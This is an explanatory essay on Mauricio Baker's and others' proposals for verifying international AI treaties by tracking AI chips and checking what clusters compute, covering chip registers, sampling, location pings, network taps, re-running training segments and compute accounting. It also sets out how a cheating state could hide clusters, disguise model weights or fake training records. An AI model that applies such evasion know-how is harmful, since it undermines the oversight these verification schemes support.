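# Mauricio Baker's proposals for tracking AI chips and verifying what they compute

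## What has to be verified, and how Baker divides the task

Mauricio Baker researches AI hardware policy. He studies how states could check that other states follow rules on powerful AI systems, chiefly by tracking AI chips, which are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that train and run AI models efficiently. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mauricio Baker* page, he is a doctoral affiliate there and a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND, an American policy research institute.

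This kind of checking is called verification, a term from arms control. States want it because a state that holds only its own AI companies to strict safety rules still faces the hazards of everyone else's systems, and may also have weakened its own industry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance on this worry. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance answered that he did not know, since China might not pause. Verification remains an open problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, describes methods of varying maturity and calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept.

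Baker came to the subject by studying nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reviews the record of nonproliferation treaties, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. It concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI development that uses the most compute (computing power, or the amount of computation done with it) would mostly be no greater than those states had already managed with nuclear arms. Baker recommnds preparing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and setting up an initial, incomplete inspection system with enough legal authority for states to close its gaps quickly once they had the will. In the nuclear record that supports his conclusion, the strongest widely used verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failure, but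 weaker earlier systems missed secret facilities, and nobody can count the programs that stayed secret.

In 2025 Baker led a much longer RAND working paper with Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim. It is an early draft and has not been formally peer reviewed. The team reviewed the literature, and Baker interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions. He also designed the research method, formulated the framework and wrote most of the text, so the division of the task into four parts is his own. The analysis of the methods is joint work, and Kulp and Marks contributed much of the technical content.

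### Prover, Verifier and declaration

Baker and co-authors take the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover is the state or company that must show it follows the rules, and the Verifier is the state or international body that checks. Nuclear arms control has had both types of Verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

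Each round of checking starts with a declaration, a confidential report in which the Prover lists the large clusters it owns and what it used them for. A cluster is a set of connected servers holding AI chips, and a data center houses one or more clusters. A cluster's workloads are the programs that run on it, whether they train a model or serve one to users.

States have disclosed information like chip ownership before; the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Information about chip use is more sensitive because it would include model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data, users' prompts and training code, which are most of what an AI company would least want a rival to see. Baker and co-authors therefore want protected hardware to examine this information, so that the Verifier learns little beyond whether the Prover complied.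 They mostly leave aside enforcement, meaning how states would respond to cheating, through sanctions or otherwise.

### Why chips are the thing to count

A Verifier could instead try to account for other ingredients of AI. Baker and co-authors compare ingredients by how specialized they are and how much physical space they take up. Inspectors of a specialized resource seldom have to look into unrelated activities, and bulky things are harder to hide.

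High-end AI chips are fairly specialized for large-scale AI and fairly hard to hide. Algorithms are about as specialized but easy to hide, because they take up almost no room. Datasets are just as easy to hide, and similar collections of text are also used in small projects. Staff fall somewhere in between. Large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, but they do not spend all their time on it, and many others could learn to do the work. Electricity is harder to classify. Generating it takes power plants, and a large AI data center often has its own substation, but everybody uses power, and an owner can make the data center's power use less noticeable by spreading chips over many sites.

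Chips are still harder to monitor than the material for nuclear weapons. Baker noted that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Computing power is also much more dual-use than fissile material, according to Cankaya and colleagues, since the same machines can train a prohibited model or serve a harmless one. The Verifier therefore has to learn what the chips did as well as find them.

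### What counts as large-scale

The scheme covers only large-scale AI, which Baker and co-authors define as development or deployment that uses thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. The chips can be in different places as long as a single entity controls them. Baker and co-authors deliberately give no exact figure. A slightly smaller cluster can usually run the same workload in slightly more time, so no particular number marks where danger begins. They leave it to policymakers to set a threshold and revise it as they learn more.

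A much lower threshold would extend to consumer electronics. The authors estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a Verifier who wanted to police tens of AI chips would have to be sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would nonetheless start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. It is one of eight proposals for controlling AI hardware that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*.

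The higher threshold excludes small models and small deployments of the most capable ones. Baker and co-authors see some merit in this because it limits government overreach, but they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without wide deployment. The threshold also limits precision. A Verifier might confirm that 90 percent of a frontier model's training data met a rule but be unable to confirm the rest, which can involve too little compute to notice. As hardware and algorithms improve, the same capability takes fewer chips, so the authors doubt that verification could keep any fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest systems while people prepare defenses.

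A rule is within this scope if officials can state it as a measurable property of AI models, data or code. One example is a required risk test before wide deployment. States might also agree to halt work on a model while its risks remain unmanageable. A breach would then produce a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history. Or a state might promise other countries access to its best model, and the Verifier would confirm that the answers sent abroad come from that model. Rules on a company's general cybersecurity or ownership structure are not necessarily covered.

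### The four subgoals

Baker started from the practice of the IAEA, which checks that a state's declaration is correct and complete. He wanted a set of checks that would logically guarantee compliance, and those two are not quite enough, because a Prover could submit a correct and complete declaration that openly describes a violation. Baker and his co-authors therefore set out four claims, which they call subgoals. To see how they differ, suppose a company must put every new model through a risk test before offering it to the public.

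Subgoal 1.A is that the Prover reports its declared workloads truthfully. The company would breach it by declaring that its servers run a model that passed the test when they run a stronger, untested one. The check must cover training, inference (running a trained model to get outputs) and non-AI work, because a false label on any of these could hide a violation.

Subgoal 1.B is to verify that the declared workloads have the properties the rules require, because a truthful report can still describe a forbidden workload. The company might openly declare its new service and hope nobody notices the missing test. Another Prover might honestly submit training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. Catching such violations depends on the quality of the Verifier's tests. Baker and co-authors treat writing rules and tests that capture real danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

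Subgoal 2.A requires that the clusters the Verifier knows about did nothing large-scale that the Prover failed to declare. The company in the example would violate it by declaring its public service accurately but also using spare capacity on the same machines to deploy an untested model.

Subgoal 2.B is that there are no hidden large-scale clusters, either in a known data center or elsewhere. Nuclear inspections have failed at a similar task. Baker recounts that in 1991 the world learned Iraq had nearly built a bomb through a secret program in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The inspection system focused on declared facilities.

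The four claims together imply compliance. If a large-scale use of compute is declared, 1.A and 1.B together establish that it is compliant. If it is undeclared, it must have run on either a known cluster, which 2.A rules out, or a hidden one, which 2.B rules out. In practice, each claim holds only with some probability, so the conclusion does too.

A Prover could also exploit this division by splitting a large violation into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Baker and co-authors suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold each time the goal is divided. After two divisions, each subgoal has a quarter of the original threshold, so four pieces that each fall below it cannot add up to the original threshold. The drawback is that every check must detect smaller violations.

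Other researchers already use Baker's numbering to define the scope of their work. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed a device to record all traffic in and out of a data center, aim at 1.A and 2.A. They leave it to others to judge declared workloads, and they don't cover hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that have escaped it. Baker's 1.A, 1.B and 2.A all fall under the first part, while 2.B covers the other two. Separating new chips from hidden ones is useful because Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable first as dangerous models come to need less compute. Baker's finer division of the monitoring work is more useful for designing checks, because proving that a report is true takes different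 evidence from proving that the reported workload is allowed.

Some rules can be verified with only part of the scheme. For a cap on how much computing power a state may own, the Verifier needs declarations of ownership and subgoal 2.B, because what the chips are doing doesn't matter. If a rule only requires a company to run something, such as the model it promised its customers rather than a cheaper substitute, 1.A is enough. A ban that covers only training saves less work. The Verifier must still establish how much compute went to training and how much to other uses, but it can then skip the details of the other uses.

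### Six layers and the weakest link

The subgoals define what a Verifier must establish. Baker and co-authors identify more than 20 methods for doing this and group the more promising ones into six verification layers. The rest serve only as supplements. Each layer is a set of similar methods, with similar assumptions and drawbacks, that together cover all four subgoals.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
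|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Security functions inside the AI chips record what the chips ran | Attackers can probably break current versions |
| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power draw and similar signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Estimates are imprecise |
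| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties struggle to confirm the findings |

A state could rely on one layer or combine several. The protection this gives depends on the weakest subgoal, because a Prover who wants to cheat needs only one way to evade verification.

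Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a breach of 1.A, 90 percent for 1.B, 90 percent for 2.A and 60 percent for 2.B. A careful cheat would build a hidden cluster, where the chance of detection is lowest, so the whole arrangement would catch that cheat 60 percent of the time. Better checks on the known clusters would not raise that figure, but a second, independent way of finding hidden ones would. If it also had a 60 percent chance of success, both methods would fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and detection under 2.B would rise to 84 percent. Baker and co-authors present the weakest-link rule as an approximation. A cheat might accept a higher risk of detection to avoid the expense of a secret data center, or might spread a violation over several subgoals.

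The 84 percent figure also assumes that the two methods are independent. If the second finds only a quarter of the hidden clusters that the first misses, the combined figure is 70 percent. Real layers can fail together because a government that confines a violation to a small, well-vetted and closely watched group weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once. This risk is partly offset because defeating the technical layers usually takes accomplices, any of whom might talk.

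The six layers overlap, particularly in how they deal with hidden clusters. The Verifier can't use taps or sensors to check machines that don't have them, so the layers that rely on these devices need something else for 2.B. One option is a chain of custody, a checked record of where each chip is and who owns it from factory to destruction. Another is a compliance lock, which stops a server from running workloads that break the rules. The on-chip layer also relies on a lock, built into the chip itself, but this works only after someone has found the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with the help of staff-based checks and satellite images.

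## Tracking chips and finding hidden data centers

Evidence of hidden large-scale clusters (subgoal 2.B) can come from records of where chips went after leaving the factory, from signs of the buildings that house them, or from people who worked on the project.

### A record for every chip

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of custody in one paragraph and leaves most details unspecified.

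When a chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer could enter it in a register under an identifier that is hard to copy. Its owners would report each move or change of ownership. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips from the register to check that each is at its recorded location and belongs to its recorded owner. When a chip wears out, its owner would show inspectors that the chip has been destroyed, so that nobody can write off a working one as scrap. Cameras could watch the racks between visits. The IAEA already uses cameras that reveal tampering, and its inspectors check them on site. Baker and co-authors suggest that people who own only a few chips could be exempt.

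The register has to list owners because a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues against tracking by pointing out that a chip in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. For a treaty, this is a reason to record who controls each chip as well as where it is, since chips in many places count as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

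Tracking can start at the factory because so few companies make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would require. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at the few known plants.

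Following the chips afterwards costs more. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and account for every sealed crate until it reached its destination, which is costly and hard to do for millions of chips. Checking a random sample of chips is much cheaper.

### How many chips to visit

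Suppose a register lists 4 million chips, which is about how many data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) Nvidia shipped in 2023, by an estimate that Baker and co-authors cite. If the Prover has moved 10,000 of them, or 0.25 percent, to a hidden cluster, each random check has a 99.75 percent chance of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The chance that *n* checks all miss the moved chips is 0.9975 to the power *n*, which falls to 10 percent at about 920 checks. The Verifier therefore has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing after about 920 checks, and a 99 percent chance after about 1,840.

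The Verifier needs more checks when a smaller share of chips is missing. If only 1,000 chips were missing, it would need about 9,200 checks for the same 90 percent chance of detection. If 10,000 were missing from a register of 20 million, it would need about 4,600.

This arithmetic assumes the register is complete, because inspectors can't select a chip that isn't listed. It also assumes the Prover never shows the same chip twice, once under its own entry and once in place of a missing one. Hard-to-copy identifiers and simultaneous visits to several sites help prevent this. The Prover must also not know in advance which chips inspectors will ask to see.

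One missing chip would not prove that a secret cluster exists, because owners lose equipment and make clerical errors. When any finding is ambiguous, Baker and co-authors suggest that the Verifier first ask for an explanation and then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by taking more samples there. The IAEA sometimes responds to unclear results by recounting a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which is slow and costly.

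### Chips sold before tracking began

A complete register of AI chips is hard to compile because companies sold millions of them before anyone kept track. Baker and co-authors concede that these chips are a challenge and say only that the Verifier could perhaps confirm, after the fact, where many of them are and who owns them. The natural first step is to compare manufacturers' sales records with what owners declare.

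Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has found the buildings that house just 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is about a hundred times the 10,000 chips in the example above.

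If every new chip is registered, the hidden stock can't grow, so the Verifier mainly has to find chips that already existed when the agreement began. It only has to do this search once, and states that expect to want a treaty later could reduce the search by starting a register now.

### Chip smuggling and location checks

Efforts to stop smuggling are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise studied location checks with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its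 user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smugglers.

A chain of custody would record those sales. If a complete register of 20 million chips had included the 450,000 smuggled ones, about 100 random checks would have had a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors with a register and the right to visit could easily notice losses that large. The smuggling figures are therefore more an argument for tracking chips than against it.

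The CSET team compared five ways to establish where a chip is: visits by inspectors, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and ping-based geolocation, in which trusted servers send signals to a chip and time the replies, met all four criteria. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometers from the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already judged such methods harder to fool than GPS, though less precise, and recommended combining them with a chip register.

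Feldgoise's team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits in every scenario. But Feldgoise said that pings have serious limitations and that inspectors should follow up on the results. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best.

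Locating a chip to within 20 miles is often good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on the country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A treaty Verifier, however, has to know whether a chip is in the declared building, and with a 20-mile error, it could be in any other building in the city. Pings could cheaply confirm that most chips have not gone far, but inspectors would still have to check a sample in person.

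US law may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense package, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. The group includes the Chip Security Act, according to Faisal. As of December 4, the act was not yet law.

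The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department could choose periodic audits instead of pings, and objects that the text does not require the audits to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can prepare for the audit, which would also defeat the sampling scheme above. The bill would also allow company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible* (2026). Attestations would be of little use in a treaty, because the Prover's own statement is what needs to be checked.

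People in the chip industry have disagreed about whether tracking can work. Nvidia staff privately said they could build the safeguards, according to an account by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, reported in Newsroom America. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

Nvidia has since taken a partial step toward tracking chips on its own. On November 30 it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It has not given a start date for the requirement. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates a chip's location from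 server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

These measures would not verify a treaty as they stand. Feldgoise says export enforcement aims to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, and considers complete prevention impossible. A treaty Verifier has to be reasonably sure that no large cluster is unaccounted for anywhere, including in the United States, where American export rules don't cover chips that never leave the country. China would have little reason to trust location reports from an American company's software, and the United States would have little reason to trust reports from Chinese software on Chinese chips. The violator might also be a government that controls the buildings and networks around the chips, which few smugglers do.

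Treaty inspectors do have a large advantage over export officials, who have to work in countries that may not want to help them. Under a treaty, the host state has agreed to let inspectors in, so a refusal is itself a warning sign.

### Looking for buildings

Chips missing from the register could be in hidden parts of known data centers or at unknown sites. For known sites, Baker and co-authors suggest that inspectors could check a data center's design and visit during construction, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear facilities to make sure that there are no secret rooms or pipes. To find unknown sites, the Verifier could look for candidates in satellite images (including infrared ones), news reports and social media, and then ask to visit. Suppliers' records could also help, because data centers need a lot of specialized equipment besides chips.

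Baker and co-authors rate all of these methods as supplements, because each is either too limited in scope to complete a subgoal or possible to evade even when inspectors do everything right. They still consider the methods worthwhile, because evading one can expose the Prover to detection by another. For example, building a data center where satellites can't see it may require hiring one of the few contractors with experience of such work, whose staff would then know about it.

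Koopmanschap and Barten are more exact about where satellites stop being useful. Data centers are recognizable from above mostly by their cooling equipment, which is more ordinary at smaller sites.

| Computing power, in H100s | Power draw | Typical cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd for such a small building |
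| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-meter container |

The cutoff is based on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below. This is one study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Small data centers are also hard to find in electricity records. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, but a 0.1-megawatt site is one among millions of mid-size commercial customers.

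These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Satellites are therefore least useful near the threshold of thousands of chips that Baker and co-authors chose. The RAND team also mentions a threshold of hundreds of thousands, which frontier projects were already approaching in early 2025. Satellites would be far more useful at that threshold, but the agreement would leave many more clusters uncovered.

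Hidden data centers are becoming harder to find because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller clusters, each of which may look unremarkable from outside. A chain of custody could still work, because it tracks chips rather than buildings, but the exemption for small owners would have to be narrow enough to stop anyone from assembling a large cluster from exempt holdings. If training ever worked well across thousands of consumer devices, registers of AI chips would not reveal it either. Baker and co-authors think staff might still expose such a project because it would probably involve many accomplices.

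### People who would know

Besides AI engineers, a secret data center needs builders, maintenance workers, guards, equipment suppliers and people to handle contracts and payments. The three staff-based layers matter most here because many kinds of workers could notice a hidden site. These layers need no new hardware, so states could also set them up sooner than the technical layers.

Baker and co-authors propose that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by the Verifier, so that whistleblowers can report safely. Ordinary encryption would not protect someone whose employer may be filming the room or have compromised the computer. Every visit would last equally long so that whistleblowers would not stand out. Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest firms, such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. The Verifier would therefore have to choose the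 most relevant staff and check that they really do the jobs listed, for example by testing their knowledge of the role.

Employees can help the Verifier even if they don't know of any violation. The Verifier could let staff read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are accurate. A technician might notice that the declaration lists fewer servers than the technician installed. Staff would review the declaration on a computer supervised by representatives of both sides, who could not see the screen. The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and the Prover could ask its staff afterwards whether the Verifier had pressed them for trade secrets.

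Money and asylum could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helps secure, and reported about $600 million in awards for 2023. To discourage false accusations, the Verifier could pay only after independently confirming a report. Baker and co-authors don't know whether such incentives would work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each as little as possible.

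Interviews are meant to get information from people who do not intend to reveal any. Accomplices have to keep their lies consistent under questioning, and some may fail. Reliable lie detection would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and his coauthors do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

National intelligence agencies can work without the Prover's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Not every state has a capable agency, but in an agreement that included the United States and China, smaller parties might rely on those two to watch each other. The proposal would leave spying to national agencies because authorizing an international body to do it would expose states to new risks.

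All three layers depend on large projects needing many people. As evidence, Baker and co-authors counted the contributors named in the papers on three earlier models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out data center and supplier staff. The GPT-4 figure also excludes staff at Microsoft, which supported the training infrastructure.

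These counts are now out of date, and AI systems write much of the leading companies' code. A developer that needs fewer engineers also has fewer potential whistleblowers. This probably matters most for violations inside known data centers, where a small team could run a forbidden workload on existing machines. A hidden data center still requires people to build it, deliver the equipment and keep it running, so automating software work removes fewer of the witnesses who matter for 2.B.

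Baker and co-authors also suggest requiring developers to train AIs used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A Prover could remove or omit that training, but as long as people had to decide on this or carry it out, one of them might report it.

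## Checking what the chips ran

Once the Verifier knows where the large clusters are, it can use the three technical layers to find out what they did.

### Certificates signed by the chips

Signed records could serve every subgoal that concerns known clusters: 1.A (the Prover reports its workloads truthfully), 1.B (they follow the rules) and 2.A (the declaration leaves out nothing large). The records depend on secure boot, a hardware feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software controls how the chip behaves, so it can keep records for the Verifier if nobody can replace it unnoticed. The chip also needs a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages and that the chip's owner can't read.

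In Baker and co-authors' scheme, the Prover labels each workload as training or inference when loading it onto the cluster, and specifies which parts of memory will hold the model weights, training data or users' prompts. The system software compares the label with the code and with the way data moves while the workload runs. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights. The software then signs a certificate, which identifies the code and data that produced a trained model, or the model and prompt that produced a piece of generated text. Tests for 1.B can run on the same chips using Confidential Computing (hardware features that let an agreed program use secret data without exposing it), and the chips can sign the results too.

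Labeling code, models and data correctly is the hard part, because a Prover could disguise weights as ordinary data. The software therefore can't assume that whatever leaves the cluster at the end is the model. Baker and co-authors list reliable identification despite such disguises among the open research problems.

For 2.A, the Verifier must also know that it has all the certificates. A chip could store a running count of certificates that only the approved software can change. If the count is 412 and the Prover hands over 409 certificates, three are missing. Or each certificate could record how much compute the workload used. If 1,000 chips ran for 100 hours, the certificates should add up to about 100,000 chip-hours. Chips could also limit their own functions until the Verifier confirms that it has received the latest certificates, but this would give the Verifier some power to shut the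 cluster down.

Simple versions of the certificates already exist. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which an engineer submits a training job to a platform, which hashes and signs its records. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A checker can later confirm that a model or dataset matches its signed record. That is useful for 1.A, but it would not reveal a training run done outside the platform on the same machines. Today's chips are also not secure enough for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial signing features and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

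### Tapping the network

Network taps are separate devices, so they do not rely on the Prover's chips. Large workloads need many chips working together, so the traffic between the chips contains evidence of what they are computing. Taps could serve 1.A and 2.A.

Under the protocol that Baker and co-authors sketch, the taps would log random samples of what goes into and out of the chips, including kernels, the small programs that the chips run. The Verifier would re-run some of the kernels on a trusted cluster (a small one that both sides physically guard) to check that they do what they are supposed to do. It would then check whether the samples fit the declared workload and nothing else.

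Nobody yet knows how to do this last step reliably. The Verifier could work out what traffic the declared code should produce and look for differences, or it could try to reconstruct the code from the logged kernels and data. Both are difficult because a few lines of high-level code turn into very many low-level operations, and the Prover may have written the code to mislead.

Taps that capture more data are also harder to install. Connections between a chip and its memory, or between neighboring chips, carry terabytes per second. A tap there would capture nearly everything, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the server, parts of which are proprietary or share a package with the chip. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and use more open and modular equipment. Taps are easier to add there, but they miss data exchanged between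 chips in the same server. Even at that speed, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so taps would have to keep samples or analyze the data as it passes. If the traffic is encrypted, the Prover would have to share the keys with the protected machines that analyze it.

Cankaya and colleagues place their taps at the edge of the data center, which avoids the fastest connections. Their device hashes everything that enters or leaves, while the Prover stores the data. The Verifier can later pick any hash and demand the matching data for a check in a protected facility. If the Prover had changed the data, the hash would no longer match. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is.

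This is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would also leave a gap in 2.A, because taps at the edge don't directly stop anyone from running a secret workload. They make it hard to get the results out, which matters less if the Prover can use the results inside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues are working on additional taps for the internal network.

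### Re-running samples of the work

A Verifier can test a declaration by redoing some of the declared work, without watching the cluster. This serves 1.A. Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of a model partway through training. The Verifier picks random pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint on a trusted cluster, trains it on the declared data and checks that the result is close to the later one. For inference, it re-runs a random sample of prompts. Many simulations and other non-AI programs also save intermediate states, so they can be checked the same way.

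Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments between checkpoints and 1 percent of them are false. Re-running 300 random segments gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment, and uses 3 percent of the original compute. If the original run used 10,000 chips, about 300 similar chips could do the checking in the same time.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs in science, shows how to organize the sampling. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist hashes that epoch's checkpoints and publishes a combined hash. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will check, so the scientist can't prepare those segments specially. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for the drawn segments and deletes the rest, so storage never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already drawn. The verifier re-runs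 each drawn segment and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

Matching segments don't quite prove that the training took place as declared. Baker and co-authors require that running the declared workload produce the claimed results, and that it be infeasible to produce such a declaration without running the workload. Re-running segments tests only the first requirement. Someone might fake records that pass this test, and the false parts might be so few that a random sample misses them.

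The Prover would have to start training from verifiably random weights and feed in the data in a verifiably random order, which rules out any forgery that depends on carefully chosen starting values or a carefully arranged sequence of data. The Verifier could also run tests that need little compute on every checkpoint. For example, models tend to memorize their most recent training data, so each checkpoint should show traces of the data used just before it. Choi and colleagues proposed these safeguards in 2023 and supported them with experiments, but Baker and co-authors stress that those experiments were limited and that someone may find new attacks. To guard against code written to deceive the Verifier, Baker and co-authors suggest requiring training code to have a standard structure.

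Random data order does not work for some reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it learns and nobody can shuffle the data beforehand. The Verifier would instead have to check how the model generated the data. This gap is important because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Getting the same answer twice

Even when no one cheats, re-running a computation may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word of the output, and everything after that word may then differ.

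Baker and co-authors found six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, and a fairly simple remedy for each:

- If the program makes random choices, the Prover records the seeds, the numbers that determine those choices.
- In some models, how the model handles one prompt depends on the other prompts in the batch, so the Verifier re-runs whole batches.
- Using whole numbers instead of decimals removes most rounding differences.
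- Both sides agree on how to handle numbers that are too large to store.
- They also agree on how to round the divisions that remain.
- The Verifier repeats a computation if a rare hardware error may have affected it.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system designed to make language model inference on GPUs repeatable to the last bit. Every honest run with the same model, chip architecture, prompt, seed and settings should produce the same output, so the Verifier can check a run by repeating it and comparing the outputs. But the Verifier needs the same type of chip as the Prover, and may not trust the company that makes it.

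The other option is to accept small differences and measure them. *DiFR* (2025) has the verifier recompute the provider's outputs and score each token (a word or part of a word) on how well it fits the declared model and settings. Averaged over many tokens, the scores help distinguish numerical noise from a different model, a cheaper numerical format or changed settings. Providers would not have to rebuild their software, but the result is statistical, so small deviations may pass. Training will probably need this tolerance too. Baker and co-authors note that in some training experiments, hardware randomness was small compared with the signs of cheating.

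### Adding up the compute

Re-running can confirm that a declared workload is real, but it can't show that the cluster did nothing else. For 2.A, Baker and co-authors propose compute accounting, which checks that the declared workloads add up to nearly all the compute the chips could have done. Analog sensors, such as electricity meters attached to each server, show how many hours the chips were active. The Verifier then calculates how many of those chip-hours the declared work explains:

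chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a workload achieves. It can range from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the engineers' skill.

Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, are active for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. The Prover declares one training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and re-runs confirm it. How much of the cluster's time this run accounts for depends on the utilization the Verifier assumes.

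| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Share unexplained | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 20.8 million | 4 percent | 360 |
| 50 percent | 16.7 million | 23 percent | 2,300 |
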